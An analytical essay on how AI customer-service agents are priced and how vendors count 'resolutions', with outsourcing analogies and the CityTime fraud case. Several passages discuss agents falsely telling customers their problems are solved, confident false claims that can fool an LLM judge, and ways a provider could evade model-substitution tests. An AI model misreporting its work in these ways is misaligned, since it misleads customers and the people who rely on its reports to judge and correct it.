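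An agent that admits it has given up sends 2,000 more customers a month to the shop's staff, and the shop will soon complain. If the agent tells those customers that it has solved their problems, the staff see no sudden rise in work, and the shop may take months to notice. Some customers will come back, and the vendor must pay to serve them again. Even if the agent then does the full 60 cents' worth of work for each of them, the vendor saves money unless more than 83% of the 2,000 return. Charging by the token would let the vendor collect a second payment from the shop when customers return. The flat fee instead gives the vendor some reason to solve problems the first time, though that reason is weakest where customers give up or don't realise that anything went wrong.

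Many subscriptions come with a usage allowance, which changes the vendor's incentive partway through the month. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* lists a 2025 plan from the agent company Manus that cost $19 a month for 1,900 credits, enough for two or three complex tasks. While a buyer still has credits, the vendor saves money by doing less. Once the credits run out, failed attempts encourage the buyer to purchase more, as under per-token pricing.

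A real reduction in effort can have several explanations. Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort to medium, and explained in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026) that at the higher setting the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to freeze. Medium effort had done slightly worse in internal tests, but it was much faster and made users' allowances last longer. Anthropic reversed the change after about five weeks because users said they preferred the more intelligent setting.

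Anthropic traced other complaints to two further changes. It had told the model to keep its final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more, and one evaluation later showed that this reduced performance by 3%. A bug had also caused the agent to keep discarding its earlier reasoning. The bug doesn't look like cost-cutting, since Anthropic believes it made the system process text again, which used up customers' allowances faster.

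Developers who paid by the token through Anthropic's API were unaffected. That fits the theory that flat fees encourage providers to economise, but the changes were all to Claude Code and related products, so the difference may have had nothing to do with pricing. Anthropic denies ever degrading its models intentionally. It has an interest in saying so, though it concedes that it knowingly gave up some quality for speed. Users noticed because they could compare the agent with how it had worked a few weeks earlier, which a new customer could not have done. None of this involved an agent lying about whether it had finished.

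### Serving a cheaper model

A vendor can also cut its costs by running a cheaper model than the one it sold. It can keep the saving under both kinds of pricing, because a seat fee doesn't fall when the vendor's costs do, and a per-token vendor can keep charging the advertised model's rate. A seat contract may not name a model, in which case the vendor could switch models without breaking the contract.

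Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested whether a buyer could detect such a switch. Detection was very hard in some cases, particularly when the provider used a quantised model, a copy that stores its numbers less precisely to save memory and computing. Software trained to distinguish the original's outputs from the copy's was right about half the time, no better than guessing. One large Llama model scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test, and its quantised copy scored 77.8%. Asking the model its name didn't help, because a provider can instruct it to give a different one. A statistical comparison of outputs could also miss the switch if the provider changed models on only a fifth of requests.

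Cai and colleagues concluded that buyers had no software test that would reliably catch a provider determined to hide which model it was running. Secure hardware could certify the model, and it slowed processing by less than 3% under heavy use, but providers would have to agree to install it.

Tests have since become cheap enough for routine use. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that repeatedly asks a model to make simple choices, such as picking a number or a colour at random. Models differ in which answers they give most often, so the pattern of answers helps identify the model. Among 16 models, the test usually detected when one had completely replaced another, using 250 requests that cost less than five cents in total. However, it can also raise an alarm when a provider has only added hidden instructions to the right model,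 and a provider that recognises the test questions could evade detection by sending only those to the advertised model.

Audits of resellers have found many mismatches between their models and the official ones. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) checked 24 model offerings from three unofficial resellers, and 11 failed an identity test. A Google model that answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through the official service answered only about 37% correctly through the resellers. Wu and colleagues found unexplained differences in behaviour at seven of the ten relays that undercut official prices, compared with two of the ten that did not. Relying on one test is risky, though, because when they repeated theirs two or three weeks later on 35 combinations of relay and model, the verdict changed for seven.

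Neither study proves that an operator meant to deceive its customers, although deliberate substitution is a plausible explanation for the failed identity tests. Both studies examined resellers of model access, many of them small or hard to identify, so the results are weak evidence about established vendors that sell agents by the seat and have more reputation to lose.

Buyers may struggle to tell a deliberate cut in quality from a fault, even at an established company. Users of Anthropic's Claude models reported worse answers in August and early September 2025. Anthropic investigated, and its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records the problem as resolved on 17 September. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) reports that the company's post-mortem attributed the problem to three separate bugs, and that commentators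 pointed to the difficulty of running the models on three kinds of hardware. Willison, in *Anthropic: A postmortem of three recent issues*, quotes the company's assurance that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load".

The post-mortem gives a specific technical explanation, and nothing in these accounts contradicts it. Customers had noticed that the answers were worse, but a deliberate switch to a cheaper model could have had the same effect, so they had to rely on Anthropic to learn the cause.

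### The figures behind a renewal

When a per-seat contract comes up for renewal, the buyer needs some measure of what the seats have achieved. Usage is the easiest thing to count, but it can rise because the agent works badly. An employee who has to ask four times before getting a usable answer adds four uses to the total. Estimates of hours saved look more informative, and a simple one takes the form

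hours saved = tasks marked complete × minutes assumed per task ÷ 60

The vendor often supplies these figures itself, as Microsoft does with the analytics in its Copilot plans. Adoption and usage figures don't measure whether a task succeeded, and an estimate of business impact is only as reliable as the record of completed work it is based on.

Suppose the shop's employees give their agent 1,000 tasks in a month, and the agent marks all of them complete. At 12 minutes a task, the dashboard shows 200 hours saved. With staff paid $30 an hour, that is worth $6,000, more than the $4,000 fee. Now suppose 200 of the tasks were not done, and employees needed 20 minutes to find and fix each one. The other 800 tasks saved 160 hours, but the fixes took about 67, so the agent really saved 93 hours, worth $2,800. The shop would renew a contract that loses it $1,200 a month.

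This can happen without the vendor falsifying anything. Twelve minutes may be a fair estimate for a task the agent completes, and the dashboard may have counted every "done" correctly. The time employees spend on repairs appears only in the shop's own records, if it keeps any.

If the vendor trained its agent to admit those 200 failures, employees would no longer waste time discovering them. But the hours saved on the dashboard would fall from 200 to 160 just as the vendor was asking the shop to renew.

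## What counts as a success under outcome-based pricing, and who decides?

Vendors that charge by outcome argue that their interests match the buyer's because they make more money when their agent fails less often. A failed attempt uses computing time and earns them nothing. Sierra promises in *Outcome-based pricing for AI agents* that in most cases it charges nothing for an unresolved conversation. Darragh Curran, Intercom's chief technology officer, wrote in *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) that charging per resolution tied revenue directly to the agent's performance. Marshall, a vice-president at the customer-service software company Zendesk, wrote in *Resolution is the only customer service outcome that matters* that "we only succeed when our customers do" and accused other vendors of charging for chats that merely timed out.

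The definition of success affects how much a vendor earns, as a price change at the software company HubSpot shows. In April 2026, HubSpot stopped charging $1.00 for every conversation its support agent handled and began charging $0.50 for each one the agent resolved. By the company's count, the agent was resolving 65% of conversations, so HubSpot's revenue per conversation fell to about 33 cents. Each percentage point added to the resolution rate now earns HubSpot another half a cent per conversation, whereas under the old price a better agent earned it nothing extra from the same conversations.

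Intercom's figures fit the argument too. The average resolution rate of its agent, Fin, had risen every month to reach 67% in March 2026, and by September the company claimed 76%, according to Dina (2026), in *Salesforce closes Fin and weighs a $2bn Listen Labs deal*. But language models in general improved over the same months, and Intercom's count includes customers who left without saying whether Fin had helped them.

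### What five vendors charge for

Intercom counts a conversation with its AI agent, Fin, as a confirmed resolution if the customer replies with something like "Ok thanks", and as an assumed resolution if the customer leaves after Fin's last answer without asking for more help. It charges $0.99 for either, according to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. For companies that run Fin on another firm's helpdesk software, the customer must be silent for 24 hours before a resolution is assumed, according to Fin's pricing page.

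HubSpot counts a conversation as resolved if no employee took over within 72 hours of the last message and at least one reply shared a source, such as a help article, or performed an action, such as a password reset. According to HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent*, the result is final after those 72 hours, even if someone complains later.

In July 2026, Salesforce began selling Help Agent, a support agent priced per resolution. Prasad Raje, who runs the product, gave the formal definition of a resolution in Martin's *Complete Guide to Agentforce Pricing Options*. The conversation must have at least two turns, and the customer's final feedback must not be explicitly negative. If the customer escalates to an employee, the final feedback must be explicitly positive.

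The software vendors Zendesk and Atlassian each use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether another model's work succeeded. Zendesk waits for 72 hours without a follow-up and then has its judge read the conversation. If the judge finds that the agent solved the problem, Zendesk records a verified resolution and charges for it. Otherwise, it records a contained resolution, which is free. Atlassian requires a complete answer and a favourable verdict from its judge. It currently charges nothing but plans to bill per resolution, according to Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions*.

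| | Price | Silence after an answer | Handoff to an employee | Refund or dispute | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercom (Fin) | $0.99 | Counts as success | Free, unless the buyer set up a procedure that ends in one | Charge cancelled if the customer returns to the same conversation | Intercom, by fixed rules |
| HubSpot | $0.50 | Counts after 72 hours | Free within 72 hours | Result final after 72 hours | HubSpot, by fixed rules |
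| Salesforce (Help Agent) | $2.00 | Counts after two hours in chat or ten minutes by phone | Free, unless the final feedback is positive | Salesforce can supply transcripts in a dispute | Salesforce, by fixed rules |
| Zendesk | Reportedly $1.50 to $2.00 | Counts after 72 hours if the judge agrees | Free | Buyer can dispute through customer support | Zendesk's LLM judge |
| Atlassian | Free for now | Counts if the judge agrees | Does not count | None stated | Atlassian's LLM judge |

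Craig Durr, an industry analyst, gave the Zendesk prices in TechTarget's *Outcome-based AI pricing hits a measurement problem*. *Zendesk AI Review 2026* (Díaz, 2026), published by Zendesk's competitor Aissist, says Zendesk has not published a price per resolution.

An extra false resolution doesn't always earn the vendor the listed price. The cheapest plan for Fin on other helpdesks costs $49 a month and includes 50 resolutions, so a false one among the first 50 brings in nothing. Most Zendesk plans include a monthly allowance of $2 to $10 per employee seat. At $10 a seat, a buyer with 20 seats gets $200 a month, enough for 133 resolutions at $1.50. Once the allowance runs out, Zendesk charges for further resolutions unless the buyer has changed the default setting. *Salesforce’s new prepackaged service agent gets progressive disclosure right* reports, citing an executive, that Salesforce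 also offers some clients unlimited resolutions for a fee per login or per member. Salesforce gains nothing by miscounting failures on those terms, though the client pays the same fee even when the agent fails.

### Five conversations under each rule

Suppose five customers write to the shop's support agent:

- One gets the right answer and says thank you.
- One gets a useless answer and angrily closes the window without typing another word.
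- One asks for a human employee and gets one.
- One goes quiet after an answer that doesn't work, then starts a new chat the next day about the same problem.
- One never replies to the agent's clarifying question, so the agent never gives an answer.

The table shows which of these cases each vendor would charge for or, for Atlassian, would count. It assumes that every conversation has the two turns Salesforce requires and that every answer cites a source, as HubSpot's rule usually requires. Vendors explicitly address only some of these cases, so the other entries are based on the wording of their general definitions.

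| | Intercom | HubSpot | Salesforce | Zendesk | Atlassian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thank-you | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the judge agrees | If the judge agrees |
| Angry exit | Yes | Yes | Yes | If the judge agrees | If the judge agrees |
| Request for a human | No | No | No | No | No |
| Return in a new chat | Yes, perhaps twice | Yes, perhaps twice | Yes, perhaps twice | Unclear | Perhaps twice, if the judge agrees |
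| Unanswered question | No | No | Yes | Probably not | No |

Salesforce's launch announcement promised no charge if the customer "walks away unhappy", but under Raje's definition a customer who leaves without giving feedback counts as a success after two hours. Martin asked whether that included someone who closes the tab and goes to a competitor. Raje replied that Salesforce can't see why a customer leaves or what they do next.

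Intercom is more candid, stating on its help page that it charges when a frustrated customer leaves, but not when Fin detects the frustration and passes the customer to an employee. Intercom therefore forgoes 99 cents whenever Fin detects the frustration of a customer who would otherwise have left in silence and hands them over. It does advise buyers to set rules that make Fin hand over such customers sooner.

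Intercom's help page contradicts itself on whether Intercom charges when a customer asks for a human. It says there is no charge if the customer asks for an employee at any point, but it also describes a setting that makes Fin collect information before the handoff. With that setting on, Intercom charges if the customer asks for an employee and then stops replying without supplying the information. HubSpot's definition depends on whether a handoff took place, so a customer who asks for one and gives up waiting may also count as a success.

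Intercom's refund would not cover the customer who came back in a new chat, because it applies only to the original conversation. If that customer stops replying again, the shop could pay $1.98, or $4 at Salesforce's price, for a problem that nobody has solved. Marshall promised in 2025 that Zendesk's 72-hour window would stop it charging for the same issue twice. But *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, a Zendesk help page from before the company revised its categories in May 2026, listed visits through different channels, browsers or devices as separate interactions. A customer who wrote from a phone in the evening and a laptop the next morning could have been counted twice.

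Outcome-based pricing can reward a vendor when its agent guesses what a customer means instead of asking. When Intercom's Fin isn't sure which order a customer means, it can do either. If the customer then leaves, Intercom earns 99 cents if Fin guessed but nothing if it asked. No evidence suggests that Intercom has tuned Fin to guess, but a vendor that selected whichever version of its agent earned the most would probably end up with one that asks too few questions.

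### What an LLM judge can detect

An LLM judge can reject some failures that would be billed under a silence rule. Marshall gives the example of a customer who reports a double charge, receives the reply "Let me look into that", and hears nothing more. An LLM judge should classify that exchange as unresolved. Zendesk has also raised its judge's standard. In 2024, the judge had to confirm that the agent's response was relevant. Now it has to find that the agent satisfactorily resolved the request.

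But Zendesk describes a check of the conversation's text, which can be false, as it was when the shop's agent promised a refund that had already failed. A judge that saw only those messages would have little reason not to count the conversation as a success. The Pricing Conundrum's *Outcome-based Pricing in Practice* likewise argues that neither silence nor an automated check can distinguish a satisfied shopper from one who has given up.

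Under a silence rule, an agent's false statement earns the vendor money if it stops the customer from writing back. The same statement can also persuade a judge that reads only the text. Compared with the silence rule, such a judge gives the vendor less to gain from unhelpful answers that wear customers down and more to gain from confident claims that the work is done. A judge with access to the payment system's records could catch the false statement about the refund.

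Zendesk also runs the model that judges resolutions. TechRadar's *Stop thinking of agents as software* reported that the company said it would verify every resolution "independently" with a dedicated evaluation model. That model is separate from the agent, but it belongs to the company that earns the fee. As with billing bugs, Zendesk has more reason to correct wrongful rejections than wrongful approvals.

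### Zendesk's bill and its resolution rate

TechRadar presented Zendesk's May 2026 pricing as a new model, but Zendesk had been charging per automated resolution since 2024. Zendesk (2026) told existing customers that they would "continue to be billed only for Verified resolutions". The bigger change was to the success rate on the buyer's dashboard. Before 18 May, Zendesk calculated it as

verified ÷ all conversations × 100

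and since then as

(contained + verified) ÷ all conversations × 100

In both formulas, "all conversations" also includes those the agent passed to an employee and those that involved only small talk.

Of 1,000 conversations, 100 might be small talk, 300 handed to an employee, 200 contained and 400 verified. The old formula gives a resolution rate of 40%. The new one gives 60% because it also counts the 200 contained conversations, which Zendesk's judge did not accept as solved. The buyer still pays for 400 resolutions, and the agent has solved no more problems.

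Zendesk warned customers that the rate might rise, and its dashboard shows the two categories separately. The company argues that the new figure shows more fully how much work the agent handles. The figure is a reasonable measure of how many conversations never reached the buyer's staff, but the label "automated resolution" suggests something stronger. In 2025, Marshall had criticised rivals for counting conversations that "end, but don't solve anything" as resolved.

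Díaz warns buyers not to compare their rates from before and after the change. This advice is useful to anyone who kept old reports, but the dashboard may not show a jump, because Zendesk also reclassified up to two years of past conversations. A manager who remembered a 40% resolution rate could open the same page in June and see 60% for the same past months.

Zendesk doesn't charge for the contained conversations, so the higher rate benefits it only by making the product look more worth renewing, as it would for a per-seat vendor.

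### When an employee steps in

Intercom has publicly misdescribed its own billing. At an event on 21 May 2025, it announced that a conversation would no longer count as a Fin resolution, or appear on the bill, if one of the buyer's employees replied after Fin's answer. In *Fin's flawed resolution assumption*, a post on Intercom's forum, the customer bosbeest (2025) welcomed the billing change but complained that Fin's reported resolution rate still included such conversations. Intercom replied that the announcement was wrong. It charges when the buyer's customer gets an answer and doesn't ask for further help, whether or not an employee replies.

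The customer pointed out that the claim had appeared on a huge slide next to Intercom's chief product officer. Intercom apologised and said it was considering changes to how it measured resolutions, but its current help page still states the rule. If an employee corrects a wrong answer from Fin before the buyer's customer writes back, the buyer pays for the employee's time as well as Intercom's 99-cent charge. A contributor to another forum thread, *Fin's flawed assumed resolved & pricing design*, attributed this to a clock that "only listens for customer replies".

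The rule that Intercom announced by mistake would have let a buyer avoid paying for real successes by having an employee send a friendly message after each one. The customer suspected that Intercom had abandoned the rule for that reason, though the company said only that it had described its billing inaccurately. Billing on the end user's words alone protects the vendor from this, but it ignores the employee who knows that Fin was wrong.

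### The vendor as scorekeeper

TechTarget points out that vendors choose what evidence counts as success and then bill the customer. Bill Staikos, a customer-service consultant quoted in CX Network's *Salesforce launches pay-per-resolution agent*, approves of Salesforce's move away from seat fees but asks who defines "resolved" when a customer gives up or leaves unhappy. In practice, the vendor defines it. Defenders of outcome-based pricing can point to several protections for the buyer.

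Buyers can read the rules before they sign. Intercom's help page, for example, shows that they will pay for some conversations in which the customer just stops replying. In this respect they are better off than the people who bought tokens from resellers and found thousands they could not account for. But vendors can change the rules. In March 2026, Intercom began charging for "outcomes" instead of resolutions, which added handoffs that the buyer had deliberately set up. Curran explained that some buyers want an employee to approve a disputed payment or a subscription change after Fin has done the preparation. Durr agrees that an agent has done real work if it turns a 15-minute job into a two-minute one. But Intercom earns this fee before anyone knows whether the customer's problem will be solved, so in Bain's terms the buyer is paying for an output.

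Refunds protect the buyer less than they seem to. Intercom cancels the charge even if the customer returns to the conversation in a later billing period, which is more generous than HubSpot's 72-hour limit. But the buyer gets no refund when a customer telephones, starts a new chat or switches to another company instead. Without a further penalty, refunds also do little to deter overstatement.

The logs are more useful. Intercom lets buyers open every conversation it charged for. Zendesk shows the category it assigned to each conversation and the reason. With these, a buyer can find obvious mistakes, such as a charge for a conversation in which the customer asked for help twice. The logs don't include later phone calls from a customer whose problem wasn't solved.

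A buyer that finds a mistake has to raise it with the vendor. Zendesk tells buyers to contact customer support. Salesforce offers transcripts so that both sides can check whether it applied its rules correctly, but this doesn't help a buyer who objects to the rules. Mansfield, who advises companies on negotiating with Salesforce, urges them to get examples of what does and doesn't count.

Competition has had some effect. HubSpot halved its price and stopped charging for conversations that its agent hands over. Zendesk uses its judge as a selling point against vendors that bill when a customer stops replying. But buyers still find it hard to compare list prices, because each vendor bills for a different unit. If 60% of the conversations billed at $0.99 are real successes, the buyer pays $1.65 for each problem solved. If a second vendor charges $1.50 and 95% of its billed conversations are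 real successes, the buyer pays $1.58, so the second vendor is the better deal despite its higher list price.

Competition can also loosen the definition of a resolution, because vendors advertise their resolution rates and a looser definition produces a higher rate. There is now one fewer competitor, since Salesforce completed its $3.6 billion purchase of Intercom, by then renamed Fin, on 10 September 2026. Salesforce now sells both the $0.99 resolution and the $2 one.

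### How many billed resolutions are false?

No one appears to have independently measured how often vendors charge for problems their agents did not solve. Aissist knows of no outside audit or multi-vendor study of resolution rates. Díaz, writing for the same company, found no published accuracy rate for Zendesk's judge and no third-party audit of it. Aissist competes with these vendors and would have reason to publicise such a study if it found one.

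The available figures come from vendors and unhappy customers. The customer who complained about Fin had checked four weeks of tickets, in which Fin took part in 40 and received credit for resolving 16. By the customer's count, Fin had not solved nine of those 16. That leaves seven real successes, or 17.5% of the 40 (the post says 12.5%, apparently a slip), against a reported rate of 40%. If Intercom billed all 16 at $0.99, the buyer paid $2.26 for each problem solved. But with only 16 resolutions, the true rate of false resolutions could be anywhere between about 30% and 80%, even if the tickets were a random sample. They came from a single buyer who was already annoyed, and from a version of Fin that is now more than a year old.

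Outlearn, a small vendor, has published two resolution rates for its agent, based on its own conversations. The agent resolved 46% on a strict count and 94% when silence counted as success. Some of the silent customers surely got what they needed, so the true rate probably lies between the two. The gap shows how much a vendor's rate can depend on how it counts silence. However, Outlearn gains from making its rivals' figures look inflated, and its customers may not behave like theirs.

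The obvious way to narrow the range would be to ask customers directly. Richpanel, another vendor, cites a survey of 5,728 customers by the research firm Gartner, in which only 14% of service issues were fully resolved through self-service. Even among issues that customers called very simple, only 36% were. These rates are far below those AI vendors advertise, but self-service also includes help pages and older automated systems, so the survey can't be used to correct a figure for Fin or Help Agent.

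Some vendors already collect better evidence. On its own help site, Salesforce separately tracks resolutions that the customer confirmed and those that ended without a handoff. In its launch announcement for Help Agent, the company reported that 70% of 4.3 million enquiries had been resolved, but did not state how many of those resolutions customers had confirmed.

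## What does software outsourcing show about paying for effort or for delivery?

For decades, companies have paid outside suppliers to write software and have often struggled to judge what they were buying. Research on those contracts gives some idea of what suppliers do when the client can't easily check their work. Most suppliers use one of two contracts. Under a time-and-materials contract, the client pays for hours worked and expenses, while under a fixed-price contract, the client pays a set sum for an agreed deliverable, usually after accepting it.

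Suppose the shop orders a stock-control system from a supplier whose programmers cost it $70 an hour. The supplier expects the job to take 1,000 hours and offers to charge either $100 an hour or a fixed $100,000. The table shows the supplier's profit in three situations.

| What happens | Profit at $100 an hour | Profit at $100,000 fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The job takes 1,400 hours and the supplier finishes it | $42,000 | $2,000 |
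| The same job, but the supplier stops after 1,000 hours and the shop accepts an unfinished system | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| The job takes 1,000 hours and the supplier reports 1,400 | $70,000 | $30,000 |

At the fixed price, the supplier earns $28,000 more by passing off unfinished work as complete than by finishing a job that overruns. At the hourly rate, it would lose $12,000 by stopping early but earn an extra $40,000 by billing for 400 hours it never worked.

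### How well the contracts match AI prices

Time-and-materials contracts resemble per-token pricing because the client pays for effort and bears the cost of overruns. Fixed-price contracts resemble outcome-based pricing because the supplier bears that cost and needs a recorded success to get paid.

Fixed prices resemble outcome fees less closely, mainly because a software client normally decides whether to accept the work, whereas AI vendors tend to count their own successes. A software supplier that can't finish may also owe damages, while an AI vendor that charges per resolution can abandon a difficult conversation and lose only the dollar it would have charged.

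Speed and volume also affect how much of the work a buyer can check. A client can spend a week testing a $100,000 system, but a buyer of $1 resolutions can afford to check only a sample.

A programmer at an outsourcing firm who is asked to sign a false timesheet can refuse or tell the client. An AI agent that wrongly reports success may do so in every similar conversation, without any employee having decided to mislead anyone. But its developer can correct the fault for all customers at once, which no software firm can do with its staff.

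### Which jobs get a fixed price

In 2001, the economists Patrick Bajari and Steven Tadelis proposed a theory of contract choice based on the construction industry. A fixed price encourages the supplier to keep costs down, but every change to the design means renegotiating. If the client pays the supplier's costs, changes are easy but the supplier gains little by saving money. Fixed prices therefore suit simple work that the client can specify in advance. *Design and Analysis of Contracts for Software Outsourcing*, which models software projects, similarly finds that fixed prices, though relatively inefficient, are often appropriate for simple projects.

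Companies seem more likely to pay for effort when the work is hard to predict or its quality is hard to judge. Gopal, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2003), in *Contracts in Offshore Software Development*, studied 93 projects by a leading Indian supplier, of which 38 had time-and-materials contracts and 55 had fixed prices, according to the paper's erratum. Time-and-materials contracts were more likely when the requirements were uncertain, the project was large or the supplier might run short of staff. Fitoussi and Gurbaxani (2012), in *IT Outsourcing Contracts and Performance Measurement*, cite research by Kalnins and Mayer, who found that companies prefer to pay for time when costs are hard to estimate in advance or quality is hard to measure afterwards.

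Software clients tend to avoid paying for delivery when it is hardest to tell whether the supplier has delivered. The record of fixed-price software projects may therefore make AI buyers too optimistic, because it comes largely from jobs that suited a fixed price. Many contracts combine payment for effort with payment for delivery, for example by capping the total bill under time and materials or limiting how far the client can change a fixed-price specification.

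### Profit and quality

Earlier research cited in *On Vendor Preferences for Contract Types in Offshore Software Projects* (Gopal and Sivaramakrishnan, 2008) found that offshore suppliers earn more on average from time-and-materials contracts than from fixed-price ones. A supplier may still do better with a fixed price on some projects. The two contracts tend to be used for different kinds of project, so a simple comparison of profits mixes the effect of the contract with the effect of the work. Gopal and Sivaramakrishnan therefore used a switching regression, which estimates what drives profit under each contract separately and accounts for the contracts not being assigned at random.

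The shop's supplier would have good reason to prefer the fixed price if it knew it could finish in 700 hours. It would then make $51,000, compared with $21,000 at the hourly rate. An AI vendor can be in the same position if it knows that its agent can easily handle a buyer's typical enquiries.

In *The role of contracts on quality and returns to quality*, Gopal and Koka (2010) studied 100 projects by a leading Indian supplier. Quality was higher under fixed prices, even though a supplier on a fixed price keeps whatever it saves. They attribute this to the supplier putting better-trained staff on the projects where it bore the most risk. Higher quality also went with higher profit margins, but only under fixed prices. A plausible reason is that a supplier on a fixed price has to repair its mistakes at its own expense, while one that charges by the hour can bill the client for the repairs.

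This study is the best evidence from outsourcing for paying for results, and it supports the AI vendors who say that outcome fees make them improve their agents. But a mistake costs the supplier money only if the client finds it in time to demand a repair. The study also covers only one well-established company, and its fixed-price projects may have turned out better partly because they were easier to specify.

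### Who decides that software is finished?

Under a fixed-price contract, payment usually depends on acceptance testing. The contract describes what the software must do, and the client and supplier turn that description into specific checks. For a payroll system, one check might be to enter a week of shifts and compare the pay the system calculates with the correct amount. The client runs the checks, or watches the supplier run them, and lists any faults. Once the supplier has fixed the serious ones, the client accepts the software and pays.

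Whoever writes the tests strongly influences what counts as finished. A supplier knows where its software is weak and can leave those parts out of the tests. A client understands its business better, but it may lack the technical staff to write good tests, and it can delay payment by adding new demands. An outside tester can avoid these problems if it doesn't depend on either side for its next job.

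Software can pass every test and still not work. A payroll system might underpay nurses whose shifts run past midnight because nobody tested one, or it might work for 50 users and fail for 50,000. A supplier that knows which cases the client will test can concentrate on those and truthfully report a perfect score. Some contracts also treat software as accepted if the client doesn't object within a set period, much as AI vendors count a customer's silence as a resolution.

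Disputes often start when the client's needs change. The client thinks the original description covered a new request, and the supplier considers it extra work. A sample city contract published by Law Insider, a database of contract clauses, requires the supplier to carry out any change the city orders in writing, even if the two sides disagree about how it affects the price, the schedule or the acceptance criteria. The supplier may then start building before they have agreed how to tell whether the work is done.

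### Adding more measures

Continuing services, such as running a company's computer systems, may have no finished product to accept, so clients rely on performance measures instead. Fitoussi and Gurbaxani surveyed senior IT executives in 2005 and collected data on 55 outsourcing contracts at 42 firms, most of them very large. Nearly all the clients wanted to reduce costs, and 58% of responses rated better service quality as important or very important.

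The more a client cared about quality relative to cost, the less likely its contract was to measure cost savings. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts this, because a supplier that gains from cutting costs may cut quality too. Contracts that emphasised quality also used almost two more measures, after allowing for the importance of the client's other goals.

Clients whose contracts had more of the extra measures were slightly less satisfied with the quality achieved (a coefficient of −0.09, with satisfaction rated from 1 to 5). Fitoussi and Gurbaxani describe how a supplier can improve a measure without helping the client. A supplier measured on how quickly it handles requests can take shortcuts. If the client adds a survey of user satisfaction, the supplier can look after the surveyed users at the expense of the rest of the company. Suppliers' executives said they had met many service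 targets and still left clients dissatisfied.

Their model also offers a more hopeful explanation, in which a second measure makes shortcuts less worthwhile, so response times may get worse while the service as a whole improves. A client that expected both figures to stay at their old levels would be disappointed even though the service had improved. The shop could make the same mistake if its vendor stopped counting silence as success and the reported resolution rate fell.

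The survey can't show which explanation is right. Only 14% of the companies approached took part, and clients who expected trouble may have written more measures into their contracts. But leaving a goal unmeasured is also risky. Xerox set detailed measures for many goals in a contract with the IT supplier EDS but not for some less tangible ones, and later felt that EDS had under-invested in those.

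### CityTime

New York City's payroll project, CityTime, went wrong under both kinds of payment. The city commissioned it in 1998, with a budget of about $63 million, to record employees' hours, partly to prevent timesheet fraud. Science Applications International Corporation (SAIC), a large government contractor, took over the work in 2000. At first, the city paid for fixed deliverables, and in 2001 its payroll office hired another company, Spherion, to check them.

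The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the Office of Payroll Administration's Monitoring of the Oversight* (2010) found that Spherion reviewed 94 deliverables in six months and certified only two. The 90 that received a score averaged 55 out of 100. The head of the payroll office complained to SAIC about "deliverables far below acceptable standards", but the office then removed most of the remaining reviews from Spherion's contract. From 2002, the office also paid Spherion to help manage the project, so Spherion was checking work it had helped to direct. The office later blamed the low scores on Spherion's late start, not on the deliverables.

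In 2003, a study commissioned by SAIC found that the software could not meet the city's needs. SAIC agreed to rebuild it on a new platform at no cost, and in exchange the city would pay for the size of the team and the time it worked. *DOI Issues Report From Its CityTime Investigation on Lessons Learned and Recommendations* (New York City Department of Investigation, 2014) describes the resulting 2006 amendment as a change from a fixed price to a "fixed price level of effort". The deliverable became a specified number of hours, and SAIC earned its payment once its consultants had worked them.

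The number of SAIC consultants rose from fewer than 150 at the end of 2005 to more than 300 two years later. Spherion's staff had projected that finishing the project would cost $209 million between 2006 and 2012. The New York City Comptroller found that the city paid SAIC more than $411 million in the four years to August 2009 alone.

Some of the hours on consultants' timesheets were false. Mark Mazer, Spherion's senior consultant on the project, could approve timesheets without a city employee's signature. Former consultants told investigators that they had been paid to sit around. The payroll office checked the records of 31 consultants dismissed in 2007 and found that nine had timesheets for weeks after they had left, in one case for ten weeks. On several occasions, dismissed consultants learned that they would get severance pay only if they signed blank timesheets, which others later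 filled in.

Mazer collected kickbacks worth about 80% of the revenue that two staffing companies earned from consultants he had brought in. Gerard Denault, SAIC's manager for the project, took at least $9 million from its main subcontractor, Technodyne. A court sentenced both men to 20 years in prison in 2014. The New York City Department of Investigation (2011) reported that SAIC had already agreed to refund about $2.5 million billed for Denault's time after investigating his timekeeping.

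In a 2012 settlement, SAIC agreed to forfeit $500.4 million ($370.4 million in restitution and a $130 million penalty) and to cancel more than $40 million in unpaid bills, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York (*Science Applications International Corporation Enters Into Agreement With Manhattan U.S. Attorney's Office*, 2012). The city had by then paid $652 million for the project, including $589 million to SAIC, and did get a working system, according to the New York City Mayor's Office (*Mayor Bloomberg and Investigations Commissioner Gill Hearn Announce $500 Million Payment*, 2012).

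Denault took kickbacks for almost all of his time on the project, which began in 2003, so the change of contract did not create the corruption. Some of the extra cost came from genuine requests, such as one agency's request to let managers donate unused leave, which cost $173,414. But paying for hours made every additional consultant profitable, whether or not the project needed one, and moved the cost of overruns to the city.

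The fixed price had not protected the city either. SAIC kept its contract although almost none of the reviewed work had earned certification. The contract provided for damages if SAIC failed to deliver, but the city extended the deadlines instead of claiming damages. The evidence that people lied about hours is much stronger than any evidence that SAIC lied about finishing its deliverables. The records show poor work that the client had largely stopped checking. Under those conditions, a fixed price is unsafe even if the supplier says nothing false.

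### How far reputation restrained suppliers

SAIC had a strong reason to avoid a scandal with a public client, because government contracts brought in 93% of its business. Yet when a whistleblower complained in 2005 that Denault must be receiving kickbacks, SAIC did not investigate properly, as it later admitted. The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York attributed that failure partly to managers who were too intent on showing that the project was a financial and operational success. Mazer and Denault were making millions for themselves while putting the company's reputation at risk.

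The settlement would also have been a weak deterrent on its own, because even a large penalty can be small relative to what a supplier collects over seven years. If SAIC had originally kept all of the $370.4 million it later repaid, and if the cancelled bills count as part of the penalty, the audit formula implies that overbilling would have been profitable whenever the chance of detection was below about 69%. SAIC had less to gain in practice, because it passed much of the money on to Technodyne.

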